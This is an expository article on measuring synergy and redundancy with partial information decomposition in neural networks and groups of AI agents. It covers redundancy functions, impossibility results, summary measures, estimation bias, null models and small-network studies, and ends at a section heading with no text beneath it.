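# Synergy and redundancy measured in neural networks and groups of AI agents

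## What do synergy and redundancy mean?

In information theory, synergy and redundancy are two ways the parts of a system can carry information about something. Parts are redundant to the extent that each gives the same information on its own, and synergistic to the extent that they give information available only when they are read together. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with two letters. The letters are redundant if both contain the same unencrypted message, because the recipient can lose one and still know everything. They are synergistic if one contains an encrypted message and the other contains the instructions for decrypting it, because neither is useful alone.

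The usual way to measure synergy and redundancy is partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer introduced in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). PID splits the information that a set of source variables carries about a target variable into redundant, synergistic and unique parts. Unique information is what one source carries and the others do not. Researchers have applied PID to biological neurons, gene regulation and labour markets, and since 2017 to artificial neural networks and groups of AI agents.

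Part of the interest in measuring synergy in AI comes from dissatisfaction with how loosely the term is used. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, object that AI researchers speak of "synergy" or "emergence" whenever a whole system does something its components do not, usually without a formal criterion. As a result, nobody can compare such claims or properly dispute them.

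### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. For a variable $X$ whose outcomes $x$ have probabilities $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

The logarithm measures how surprising an outcome is, and is large for rare outcomes and zero for an outcome that is certain. The sum averages this surprise over all outcomes. With a base-2 logarithm, entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0 bits.

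Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X),$$

where $H(Y|X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once one knows $X$. Suppose two fair coins, $X_1$ and $X_2$, feed a logical AND gate, whose output $Y$ is 1 only if both inputs are 1.

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $Y$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
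| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

The output is 0 three times in four, so its entropy is $\frac{3}{4}\log_2\frac{4}{3} + \frac{1}{4}\log_2 4 = 0.811$ bits. If $X_1$ is 0, the output must be 0 and no uncertainty remains. If $X_1$ is 1, the output depends on the other coin, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so $I(X_1;Y) = 0.811 - 0.5 = 0.311$ bits. (This is an average, and an observer who sees $X_1 = 1$ is less sure of the output than before.) By symmetry, $X_2$ also carries 0.311 bits. The pair, treated as a single variable, determines the output, so $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ is the full 0.811 bits.

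Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, so it detects relationships that an ordinary correlation would miss. The gate's definition gives the probabilities in the AND example, but researchers have to estimate them from finite data for a trained network or a group of agents. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014) warn in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* that plugging observed frequencies into the formulas almost inevitably causes serious bias. Researchers usually need to compare a value above zero with shuffled or control data before calling it an effect.

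### Three equations and four unknowns

For two sources, Williams and Beer's scheme comes down to three equations. Writing Red for redundancy, Unq for unique information and Syn for synergy,

$$I(X_1;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1$$
$$I(X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_2$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1 + \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Data supply the left-hand sides. The right-hand sides contain four unknowns, which is one too many.

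Two small systems with identical mutual informations show that this gap is real. One comes from a thought experiment by Wibral and colleagues. A screen shows one of four equally likely pictures: nothing, a short bar in one place, a short bar in a second place, or a long bar covering both places. One neuron responds to a bar in the first place and another to a bar in the second. Each neuron gives 1 bit about the picture, and the pair gives 2 bits. The natural description is that each neuron has 1 bit of unique information.

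The other system is a circuit from *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011), by Griffith and Koch. Each source consists of a letter and a binary digit. The two sources always share the same letter, but their digits vary independently. The target consists of that letter and a digit that is 1 when the two source digits differ. Either source alone gives the letter, which is 1 bit, but gives no information about the target's digit. Together they give 2 bits, so the natural description is 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. But the three mutual informations are 1, 1 and 2 bits, the same as for the two neurons, so no formula that uses only those three numbers can distinguish the two systems.

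Subtraction does not help either. Before PID, many researchers took the information in the pair, minus the information in each source, as their measure of synergy. Substituting the three equations shows what this difference contains:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) = \text{Syn} - \text{Red}.$$

*Multivariate information measures* (Timme, Alford and colleagues, 2011) points out that the older interpretation made synergy and redundancy mutually exclusive, whereas PID allows both at once. If no part can be negative, a positive difference means there is some synergy, and a negative one means there is some redundancy. A difference of zero establishes neither. Both systems above give zero, as does an example from Williams and Beer in which half a bit of synergy cancels half a bit of redundancy.

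So a decomposition needs one more ingredient, normally a redundancy function, meaning a formula that defines redundancy and thereby fixes the other parts; Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and no consensus. A common choice is minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets redundancy equal to whatever the less informative source carries:

$$\text{Red} = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}.$$

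MMI is easy to compute, but it uses only the individual mutual informations, so it gives both systems 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. That result suits the letters and digits but is odd for two neurons that respond to different places and vary independently. Harder, Salge and Polani made the same kind of objection to Williams and Beer's own redundancy function in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012).

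Mutual information is symmetric, meaning $X$ gives as much information about $Y$ as $Y$ gives about $X$, but Williams and Beer show that the parts it is split into also depend on which variable is the target. In their example, a variable $S$ takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often. One source shows whether $S$ is 2, and the other shows whether $S$ is 1. Confirming a 0 requires both sources, and by their measure the pair has a third of a bit of synergy about $S$. If the first source is instead the target, with $S$ and the second source as the sources, there is no synergy, because $S$ alone determines the target.

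### A copied bit, exclusive-or and AND

If both sources and the target are copies of one fair coin flip, each source carries 1 bit about the target, and the pair also carries only 1 bit. The second source adds no information to the first, so if no part is negative, the only solution to the equations is 1 bit of redundancy, with no unique information and no synergy.

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the opposite extreme. Two independent fair coins feed a gate that outputs 1 when they differ. Seeing one coin leaves the output at even odds, so each source alone carries 0 bits about it, but seeing both determines the output, so the pair carries 1 bit. Again there is only one non-negative solution, 1 bit of synergy. Because each case has only one solution, people who disagree about most other questions in PID can use both as tests. *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure* (2020),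 by Rosas and colleagues, defines synergy in terms of what one can disclose about a whole without revealing anything about its separate parts, and it also gives 1 bit of redundancy for the copy and 1 bit of synergy for XOR.

Under MMI, AND has both redundancy and synergy. In the table, each input alone has 0.311 bits of mutual information with the output, and the two together have 0.811. MMI defines redundancy as the smaller of the two single-input values. Both are 0.311 here, so redundancy is 0.311 bits and neither input has unique information. The remaining 0.5 bits are synergy.

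Two independent coins can arguably carry redundant information about the output of an AND gate. A 0 on either coin rules out an output of 1, so each coin can provide the same information about the output. This overlap comes from the gate, since the coins are uncorrelated. Riedl and Rosas call it mechanistic redundancy, as distinct from source redundancy, which comes from correlated sources.

A reader who isn't persuaded by that argument could set redundancy to zero. Each input would then have 0.311 bits of unique information, and synergy would fall to 0.189 bits. Every redundancy value in between also satisfies the equations, because each bit added to redundancy adds one to synergy and takes one from each unique term. Riedl and Rosas apply the disclosure method to the gate and get 0.311 bits of synergy. Even with fully known probabilities, this two-input gate can have anything from 0.189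 to 0.5 bits of synergy, depending on the definition, so a reported amount means little without the name of the measure.

### Robustness and efficiency

Researchers usually interpret redundancy as protecting a system against the loss of a part, and synergy as letting the same parts store more information while making the system easier to break. Wibral and colleagues present this as a choice between coding strategies. A system can represent the same information in several places to be reliable, or use the combinations of states its parts can take to maximize capacity.

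In the small examples, removing one source leaves the copied bit intact, while XOR loses its whole bit and AND loses 0.5 of its 0.811 bits. In general, removing $X_1$ loses $I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_2;Y)$, which by the three equations equals $\text{Unq}_1 + \text{Syn}$. Calculating this loss requires no redundancy function, so for AND it is 0.5 bits however one divides the total. *Shannon observables* (2025) takes a related approach to larger sets of sources. It assigns every part of the decomposition a degree of redundancy and a degree of vulnerability, and proves that ordinary entropies determine the average of each, whichever redundancy function is used.

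Some of the robustness claim is true by definition, because information that requires both sources is lost when either one is. A trained network may not fail in the same way. The measured information is about a target the researcher chose, and the network may not use that information. Parts of the network left out of a two-source calculation may also hold a copy of it. Riedl and Rosas endorse the trade-off, but they also cite a 2023 paper by Orio, Mediano and Rosas on how noise can enhance high-order statistical structure, which seems to conflict with the idea that synergy is always fragile.

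The storage claim seems weaker. Three on/off neurons hold 1 bit between them if they all copy the same bit, and 3 bits if all eight of their joint patterns occur equally often. But the extra capacity need not be synergy. The neurons responding to the left and right of the screen already use all four of their joint patterns, and the information they carry is most naturally described as unique. Riedl and Rosas appeal to the number of synergistic terms in the decomposition, which grows super-exponentially with the number of sources, but the number of terms doesn't measure the amount of information. Three on/off parts can never carry more than 3 bits, however many terms those bits are divided among.

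The robustness-versus-efficiency interpretation is therefore safest to treat as a hypothesis about trained systems. Researchers could test it directly by disabling highly synergistic parts and highly redundant ones, then comparing how much each impairs the system.

### Neurons, layers, heads, experts and agents

A source can be anything whose state varies. In an artificial neural network, the smallest source usually considered is a neuron. A neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to produce one number, its activation. A layer is a set of neurons at the same stage of the computation, whose outputs feed the next stage.

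Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of a typical model contains several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some models also contain experts, which are parallel sub-networks within a layer, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. A head or an expert outputs a long list of numbers, which researchers have to reduce to something manageable. One analysis that Riedl and Rosas describe uses the overall size (the L2 norm) of that output at each token as the variable.

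An agent is a whole system that receives observations or messages and responds with actions. It may be a small network that learned to move a figure in a simulated world, or a language model with instructions and a role in a group. For an agent, the variable is something it does, such as the number it guesses in each round of a game.

The theory does not determine what counts as a part. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that a part of a language model could be a neuron, an attention head, an expert or a layer, and that a claim about synergy holds only for the parts, target, timescale and redundancy function used to measure it. They add that the parts must differ, whatever the scale. If two agents always give the same answer, the second adds no information to the first, and their synergy is zero however well the group performs.

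## How are they measured when there are many parts?

To measure synergy in a real system, a researcher has to choose a redundancy function and decide how to handle more than two parts and how to estimate probabilities from limited data. Any of these choices can change the measured synergy, and some can make unrelated parts appear synergistic.

### Redundancy functions

Williams and Beer's function, $I_{\min}$, takes the target's possible outcomes one at a time. The information that source $X_i$ carries about one outcome $y$ is

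$$I(X_i;Y{=}y) = \sum_x p(x|y)\,\log_2\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)},$$

which is large if seeing the source makes that outcome look much more probable. $I_{\min}$ keeps the smallest of the sources' values for each outcome, then averages over outcomes:

$$I_{\min} = \sum_y p(y)\,\min_i I(X_i;Y{=}y).$$

MMI averages over outcomes first and then takes the minimum, so it is never smaller than $I_{\min}$. In Williams and Beer's example with the three-valued variable $S$, $I_{\min}$ gives 0.585 bits of redundancy and 0.333 bits of synergy. MMI gives 0.918 bits of redundancy and twice as much synergy, 0.667 bits.

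No function that keeps every part non-negative can go higher than MMI. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that if no part is negative,

$$I(X_1;Y)+I(X_2;Y)-I(X_1,X_2;Y)\;\le\;\text{Red}\;\le\;\min\{I(X_1;Y),I(X_2;Y)\},$$

and MMI sits at the upper end. The data fix the difference between synergy and redundancy, so the largest possible redundancy comes with the largest possible synergy. Substituting MMI into the equations of PID gives

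$$\text{Syn}_{\text{MMI}} = I(X_1,X_2;Y)-\max\{I(X_1;Y),I(X_2;Y)\},$$

or whatever the pair adds to its more informative member. If this is zero, there is no synergy under any non-negative decomposition. A positive value is weaker evidence, because another function may assign some or all of it to unique information.

Two of the rivals come up often. BROJA, named after the initials of five of its inventors, considers every joint distribution in which each source on its own has the same relationship to the target as in the data. It finds the one in which the two sources together carry the least information about the target, and counts any information the real pair carries beyond that minimum as synergy. Ince's common change in surprisal (CCS) goes through individual combinations of outcomes and counts overlap only where the sources both make the target's actual value more surprising or both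 make it less surprising. Its parts can be negative.

### The two-bit copy

Suppose two parts never interact, and each holds a random bit that stays the same at the next moment. The sources are the parts' present states, and the target is their joint next state. Each source carries 1 bit of information about the target, and the pair carries 2 bits, as with the two neurons that respond to different places on a screen.

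Each source doubles the probability of whichever of the four possible next states occurs, which is 1 bit of information about that state. The minimum is 1 bit for every state, so $I_{\min}$ gives 1 bit of redundancy, as MMI did for the neurons. The equations then give no unique information and 1 bit of synergy.

| Redundancy function | Redundancy | Unique to each part | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
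| $I_{\min}$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| MMI | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BROJA | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CCS | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 |

Harder, Salge and Polani based their objection to $I_{\min}$ on this system, whose two parts give the same *amount* of information but different information. They proposed an identity property, which requires redundancy to equal the mutual information between the sources when the target is just the two sources side by side. Redundancy is then zero if the sources are independent.

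The objection is not decisive. The function in the last row of the table defines redundancy as what two observers both know. Suppose both bits are 0 and each observer sees one of them. Neither knows the other's bit, but both know that the bits aren't both 1. Ruling out one of four equally likely states raises the probability of the true one from a quarter to a third, which amounts to $\log_2(4/3) = 0.415$ bits of information. Matthias and colleagues regard this as a legitimate conception of redundancy, so they would not require every function to have the identity property.

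However, the function gives an awkward result for XOR, a negative redundancy. When both coins show 0, the observers again share only the knowledge that the coins are not both 1. Only one of the three remaining possibilities gives the true output of 0, so this knowledge lowers the probability of the true output from a half to a third. The redundancy is therefore $-0.585$ bits, which the function's proponents interpret as misinformation.

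Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, reject defining one part and finding the others by subtraction, as all these functions do. Instead, they measure how much each change in an observer's knowledge reduces uncertainty. Redundancy is the reduction in going from no knowledge to common knowledge, and synergy is the reduction in going from the sources' combined separate contributions to a joint observation. Unique information depends on which source the observer sees first. Under these definitions, the two-bit copy has no redundancy or synergy.

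For systems that change over time, the practical advice is against using MMI. Liardi and colleagues discuss this setting, with two past states as the sources and the joint future state as the target. They suggest that a researcher who thinks in terms of mechanisms would expect independent parts to provide only unique information, and should choose a function consistent with that expectation.

MMI is popular partly because it agrees with $I_{\min}$, BROJA and Harder and colleagues' function when the variables are Gaussian, meaning they jointly follow a bell curve. But Liardi and colleagues describe this agreement as holding for two sources and a single-variable target. When the target is the joint next state of two parts, it consists of two variables, so the agreement does not justify using MMI.

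### Why no function has every desirable property

A better formula cannot settle the dispute, because some of the properties people want are mutually contradictory. The main theorem of Matthias and colleagues concerns three that ordinary mutual information has:

- No part is negative.
- The chain rule holds. Redundancy about a two-component target equals redundancy about one component, plus redundancy about the other once the first component is known.
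- Relabelling the outcomes changes nothing.

The proof needs only two independent fair coins, which serve as the sources. The target has two components, the first coin and the XOR of both coins. The second coin carries no information about the first, so the redundancy about the first coin is zero. Once the first coin is known, it can provide no more information as a source, so the redundancy about the XOR is also zero, and the total is 0 bits.

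If the XOR comes first, its redundancy is again zero, because neither coin alone carries any information about it. Once we know whether the coins differ, each coin determines the other. Both sources then fully determine the first coin, so the redundancy is 1 bit. The total is therefore 1 bit for the same target with its components in the other order.

This is the two-bit copy again, since the first coin and the XOR together reveal both coins. Matthias and colleagues construct a decomposition that satisfies non-negativity and the chain rule, but its result depends on the order in which the variables are listed. Listing the first coin first gives 1 bit of unique information per source. Listing the XOR first gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, which also satisfies the equations.

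A measure can satisfy any two of the three properties. $I_{\min}$ violates the chain rule, and shared exclusions violates non-negativity. Allowing negative parts is not enough by itself, because the proof needs only two much weaker assumptions, that a source with no information about the target shares none and that two sources with complete information share all of it.

Another theorem in the same paper limits the obvious fix for the two-bit copy, which is to require zero redundancy when the target is a copy of two independent sources. With three or more sources, no decomposition can meet this requirement while also being non-negative and unaffected by relabelling. For example, the three sources could be two coin flips and their XOR, with all three together as the target. Each source carries 1 bit, but the target contains only 2 bits, so some of the information must overlap. Yet any two of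 the sources are independent and determine the third, so the target is equivalent to a copy of any pair, and no pair should have redundancy. BROJA avoids the contradiction only because it is not defined for more than two sources.

Liardi and colleagues checked 19 functions against about twenty proposed properties. BROJA satisfied the most (16) and CCS the fewest (5). The count is not a ranking, because some properties follow from others and some are disputed. Readers of an empirical study learn more from whether the result holds under two functions that disagree about the two-bit copy. MMI and $I_{\min}$ agree about the copy, so repeating an MMI analysis with $I_{\min}$ does not test this weakness.

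### From two parts to thousands

With three sources, information can also be redundant between one source and a pair, or between two pairs, and so on. A full decomposition has 4 terms for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. A large language model can have over a thousand attention heads, so nobody calculates a full decomposition for all of them.

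Instead of calculating every term, Riedl and Rosas suggest that researchers can calculate only the terms they care about, use a coarser decomposition with fewer terms, decompose many small subsets and aggregate the results, or calculate a single summary number. Most studies of neural networks and agents decompose pairs or triplets. A thousand attention heads form 499,500 pairs, which is few enough to decompose, and taking a random sample of subsets can reduce the work further.

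Measuring only pairs of parts can miss synergy completely. Suppose the sources are three fair coins and the target is 1 when an odd number of them show heads. Any two coins carry no information about the target, so every pairwise measurement gives zero synergy, although the three coins together determine the target. Adding up pairs can also count the same information repeatedly. If ten parts hold copies of one bit, each of the 45 pairs has 1 bit of redundancy, but the whole system contains only one bit. An average over pairs describes typical pairs and can't be converted into a total for the system.

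O-information is the most common summary number. For $n$ variables it is

$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(X_1,\ldots,X_n)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[H(X_i)-H(X_{-i})\big],$$

where $X_{-i}$ means all the variables except $X_i$. It is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates. Three copies of one fair coin have a joint entropy of 1 bit, and each bracket is $1-1=0$, so $\Omega = 1$. Two coins and their XOR have a joint entropy of 2 bits, and each bracket is $1-2=-1$, so $\Omega = 2-3=-1$.

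O-information requires no redundancy function and no choice of target, so the dispute about the two-bit copy does not affect it. But it measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, so the two can cancel. Treating the three copies and the XOR triple as one system of six variables gives $\Omega = 0$, the same as for six independent coins.

### Information that moves between parts

PID has one target, so it can show which parts information comes from but not which parts it goes to. In *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025) extend PID to two parts observed at two successive moments. Information can be redundant, unique to part 1, unique to part 2 or synergistic at the first moment, and can take any of these four forms at the next. Their method, integrated information decomposition (ΦID), therefore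 has sixteen terms, which they group into six kinds.

| Now ↓ / Next → | Redundant | Unique to 1 | Unique to 2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Redundant** | storage | erasure | erasure | upward causation |
| **Unique to 1** | copy | storage | transfer | upward causation |
| **Unique to 2** | copy | transfer | storage | upward causation |
| **Synergistic** | downward causation | downward causation | downward causation | storage |

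The names describe patterns in the probabilities. "Downward causation" here means that the joint present state predicts an individual part's future. The calculation doesn't involve intervening on the system, so this prediction does not by itself establish a cause.

Redundancy-to-redundancy is information that both parts hold now and at the next moment. Two parts that keep copies of the same bit have 1 bit of it and nothing else. Synergy-to-synergy is information that exists only in the combination at both moments. In an example from Mediano and colleagues, a pair of random bits changes to another random pair with the same parity, so 00 becomes 00 or 11, and 01 becomes 01 or 10. Neither present bit alone predicts anything about the next state, and the two together don't predict either future bit on its own. But the pair's parity persists, which is 1 bit of pure synergy-to-synergy.

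The framework supplies fifteen equations for sixteen unknowns, so it needs a double-redundancy function in the same way that PID needs a redundancy function. Writing $X_i'$ for part $i$'s next state, the MMI version is

$$\text{Red}\to\text{Red} = \min_{i,j} I(X_i;X_j'),$$

the weakest link between any part now and any part next.

The two-bit copy is a bigger problem here than in PID. When all sixteen terms are calculated using MMI for every redundancy, the result includes 2 bits of synergy-to-synergy, even though the two copied bits never interact. Negative values in other terms partly offset this. A function that finds no redundancy in the two-bit copy assigns 1 bit to each part's unique-to-unique storage and zero to the other fourteen terms.

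Mediano and colleagues decomposed pairs of variables from 1,053 biological, physical, social and synthetic datasets, and report that their findings held when they replaced MMI with CCS. Their measure of overall integration, $\Phi_R$, had a rank correlation of 0.95 between the two versions. This is reassuring about $\Phi_R$, but it is weak evidence that the two functions agree on synergy-to-synergy, because the only redundancy term in $\Phi_R$ is redundancy-to-redundancy, which is zero for the two-bit copy even under MMI.

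### Emergence capacity and the practical criterion

Studies of AI agents have mostly used two simpler measures, both of which Riedl and Rosas describe as tests of emergence. Emergence capacity is the synergy that two parts' present states carry about their joint next state:

$$\text{Syn}\big(X_i,X_j;\,(X_i',X_j')\big).$$

In ΦID, this measure is the sum of the four terms in the synergistic row. A common procedure is to calculate it for every pair of parts and take the median. This requires no signal that describes the whole system, but it can detect only synergy between two parts.

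Its definition also includes the two-bit copy. If two parts never interact, and their present states carry $a$ and $b$ bits about their own next states, the pair carries $a+b$ bits about the joint next state. MMI then sets both redundancy and synergy to the smaller of $a$ and $b$. So under MMI, any two unrelated parts that are each somewhat predictable have positive emergence capacity. For example, two separate bits that each stay the same 90 per cent of the time have an emergence capacity of 0.531 bits.

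The practical criterion starts from a macro signal $V$, a variable computed from the whole system, such as a group's total error. With $V'$ for its next value and $n$ parts,

$$\Psi = I(V;V')-\sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_k;V').$$

If $\Psi$ is positive, the macro signal gives more information about its own future than the individual parts do when their separate contributions are added. The formula uses only ordinary mutual information, so it does not depend on a disputed choice of redundancy function, and $\Psi$ can respond to synergy among any number of parts. For the parity-preserving bits, with parity as the macro signal, $\Psi$ is $1-0=1$ bit.

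Redundancy lowers $\Psi$ because the sum counts shared information once for every part that holds it. If ten parts all keep a copy of one bit and that bit is the macro signal, $\Psi = 1-10=-9$. A zero or negative $\Psi$ does not show that synergy is absent. Suppose every part holds a copy of a shared bit plus a random bit of its own, the parity of these random bits persists, and the macro signal consists of the shared bit and the parity. The macro signal predicts 2 bits of its future, and each part predicts 1 bit, the shared one. $\Psi$ is therefore 0 with two parts, $-1$ with three, and $-8$ with ten, although there is always 1 bit of synergy.

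Mediano and colleagues found the same penalty in a related measure, which takes the whole system's information about its own future and subtracts the information each part has about its own future. In a simulation of brain activity, the measure became sharply negative as the coupling between regions approached the level that best matches recordings from awake people. $\Phi_R$, which adds redundancy-to-redundancy back, peaked near that level. This correction works for two parts, but many parts can share information in many ways, and no single term restores all of it.

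$\Psi$ can also be positive when the parts do not interact. Take ten independent Gaussian signals whose successive values have a correlation of 0.9, and let the macro signal be their total. The total carries 1.20 bits about its own next value. Each signal alone carries only 0.06 bits about that value, because the other nine also vary. These ten amounts sum to 0.61 bits, so $\Psi$ is about 0.59 bits.

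The calculation is correct, because ten numbers carry more information about their total together than separately. But the synergy here comes from the researcher's decision to add the signals up, so it shouldn't be read as coordination. Riedl and Rosas mention recent work that trained a system to find a macro signal that makes $\Psi$ large. A researcher who does this needs fresh data to evaluate the result, since a search over many possible signals will find some that score well by luck.

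They also describe a stricter criterion, which requires the macro signal to carry information about the system's future that no individual part carries. They consider this criterion the most rigorous in theory, but applying it requires the full joint statistics of the parts, which researchers can rarely estimate.

### Estimating information from data

All these formulas need probabilities. For signals that vary continuously, there are two common shortcuts.

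One approach is to assume that the variables are jointly Gaussian. The mutual information between two of them is then $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is their correlation, and for larger sets it can be computed from a table of correlations. This is fast and needs relatively little data, but it misses relationships that don't show up in the correlations. In XOR, every pair of variables has zero correlation, so the Gaussian estimate of the information is zero. The approach can still detect synergy that arises when a target depends on the sum of its sources.

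The other shortcut is binning, which sorts values into ranges and counts how often each combination occurs. It can detect XOR-like relationships, but the result depends on the number of bins. A neuron whose values are sorted into 2 bins can carry at most 1 bit, while one with 30 bins can carry up to about 4.9 bits.

Trained networks need some such step even with unlimited computing power, because most are deterministic when in use, so the same input always produces the same activations. Suppose a researcher shows a network 1,000 different images from ten equally common categories, and one neuron's activation differs at least slightly for each image. Its exact value then identifies the image, so the neuron appears to carry $\log_2 1000 = 9.97$ bits about the image and all 3.32 bits about the category. The same is true of every other neuron with distinct values, even one that is useless for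 the task. These neurons are all measured as completely redundant, with no synergy between any two. If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information between input and activation is usually infinite.

Binning avoids this by treating nearby activations as equal, and adding random noise does so by making them hard to tell apart. Both methods impose a resolution that the network does not have. The resulting number describes the network at that resolution, so a finding is more credible if it holds across several bin sizes or noise levels.

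### Why small samples produce synergy

Two independent fair coins have zero mutual information, but an estimate based on the observed frequencies from two tosses of the pair averages 0.25 bits. A quarter of the time, both coins change face between the tosses, so they look perfectly related and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise, at least one coin shows the same face twice and the estimate is 0.

More data reduces the bias, and more categories increase it. For independent variables with $K_X$ and $K_Y$ possible values and $N$ observations, the average error is approximately

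$$\frac{(K_X-1)(K_Y-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

A pair of sources has more possible states than either source alone, so the bias inflates the pair's information more, and the difference looks like synergy. Suppose two unrelated agents act at random, and a researcher records 200 observations and sorts each agent's actions into three bins. Each agent has 3 states and their joint next state has 9, so each agent's estimated information is about $2\times8/277=0.06$ bits too high. The pair has 9 states, so its estimate is about $8\times8/277=0.23$ bits too high. Under MMI, the estimated emergence capacity is roughly 0.17 bits when the true value is zero.

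The same bias tends to lower the practical criterion $\Psi$ instead, because $\Psi$ subtracts one inflated estimate for each part. With ten agents, three bins per variable and 200 observations, the error in $\Psi$ is about $(1-10)\times4/277=-0.13$ bits.

One correction subtracts the approximate error given by the formula. Another repeatedly shuffles the data to break the relationship, recalculates the measure each time, and subtracts the average. Both corrections are approximate. The formula becomes unreliable when many combinations occur only once or never. Correcting each mutual information separately also leaves some bias in MMI, because the larger of two noisy estimates tends to be too high.

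### Null models

A null model consists of shuffled or simulated data without the effect being tested. The researcher calculates the measure on many such datasets and checks how often it reaches the value observed in the real data. If 999 shuffled datasets all give lower values than the real data, the probability of a result this high under the null model is about 1 in 1,000.

The meaning of a small probability depends on what the shuffling destroys. For example, the two separate bits each stay the same 90 per cent of the time. Putting the time steps in random order removes all connection between present and future, so emergence capacity falls close to zero. The real value of 0.531 bits then appears highly significant, but this only shows that the bits have some persistence.

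A better null model for interaction pairs one bit's history with another bit's history from a separate run. This keeps each bit's persistence but destroys any relationship between the two. The re-paired data also give about 0.531 bits, so the real system's value is not evidence of interaction. The same comparison would show that this is also true of the ten independent signals whose total passes the practical criterion. For a trained neural network, a copy with random weights can serve a similar purpose because it has the same architecture without the training.

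Ordinary shuffling is also too lenient a test when successive observations resemble each other. In that case, 200 time steps contain fewer than 200 independent observations, so the estimate from the real data varies more by chance than estimates from shuffled data. Shifting a whole series in time, or moving it in long blocks, preserves most of that resemblance.

A related problem in pairwise studies is that the pairs overlap. Among a thousand heads, each head belongs to 999 of the 499,500 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. To find out whether a result is stable, a researcher has to repeat the analysis on independently trained networks or separate runs of a group of agents.

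## What has been measured among the neurons of small networks?

Researchers can do a full decomposition of a layer of five neurons, and a layer of ten has only 45 pairs, so small networks let them avoid many of the shortcuts that larger ones require. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (Proca, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether synergy increases when a network has to combine inputs or learn several tasks. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) measured how many neurons one has to observe to get a piece of information about the right answer. *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* (Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia, 2022) searched each layer for its most synergistic group of neurons and tested how well a network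 performed with that group alone.

The studies differ in almost every choice that the measures leave open.

| Study and task | Layers analysed | Sources | Target | Measure | Treatment of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proca and colleagues, logic gates | two hidden layers of 10 | pairs of inputs or neurons | whole next layer | MMI, repeated with $I_{\min}$ | 3 bins, other numbers as a check |
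| Proca and colleagues, simulated arena | two hidden layers of 10 | pairs of inputs or neurons | whole next layer | MMI, repeated with $I_{\min}$ | bins |
| Proca and colleagues, decision tasks | one recurrent layer of 10 | pairs of inputs or neurons | hidden layer at the next moment | MMI | Gaussian copula |
| Ehrlich and colleagues, image recognition | hidden layers of 5 | all five neurons | class label | shared exclusions | 8 levels built into the network |
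| Clauw and colleagues, digit recognition | three hidden layers of 20 | groups of neurons, plus the label | none | O-information | Gaussian copula |

Hidden layers lie between a network's input and output. The Gaussian copula method replaces each variable's values with their ranks, spreads the ranks along a bell curve and applies the Gaussian formulas. It works without binning the values, but it misses XOR-like relationships.

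### Logic gates and dropout

Proca and colleagues trained their simplest networks on two input bits, either to copy the first bit or to output the XOR of both. They then decomposed the information that each pair of neurons carries about the next layer, averaged the results over pairs, and divided by the mutual information. The results are therefore shares, so if the share of synergy rises, the combined share of redundancy and unique information must fall.

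Proca and colleagues trained some of these networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons on each training pass so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Dropout increased the share of redundancy in the hidden layers for both gates (p < 0.001, with ten networks per condition). In the copying networks, it also reduced the redundancy and synergy that the two inputs carry about the first layer. It did not do so in the XOR networks, which need both inputs. They conclude that dropout makes a network discard irrelevant information and store relevant information several times over.

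A larger share of redundancy doesn't by itself establish the second part of that conclusion. Suppose one neuron carries only the relevant bit and another carries both the relevant bit and an irrelevant one. Redundancy is then 1 bit out of 2. If the second neuron stops carrying the irrelevant bit, redundancy becomes 1 bit out of 1, although the network has made no additional copy. Removing neurons gives better evidence of extra copies. The copying networks trained with dropout kept their accuracy until more than half of their neurons were gone.

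The number of bins could easily affect the results, because a two-bit gate has only four possible inputs, or 2 bits of information. With three bins, a neuron can separate the inputs into at most three groups, so it can carry at most 1.5 bits. With ten bins, a single neuron can identify all four inputs, and any two neurons that do so are completely redundant. Proca and colleagues repeated the analysis with 3, 4, 5 and 10 bins and found qualitatively similar results. They added these checks, along with tests on layers of twenty neurons, after their 2022 preprint.

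### Removing neurons and retraining them

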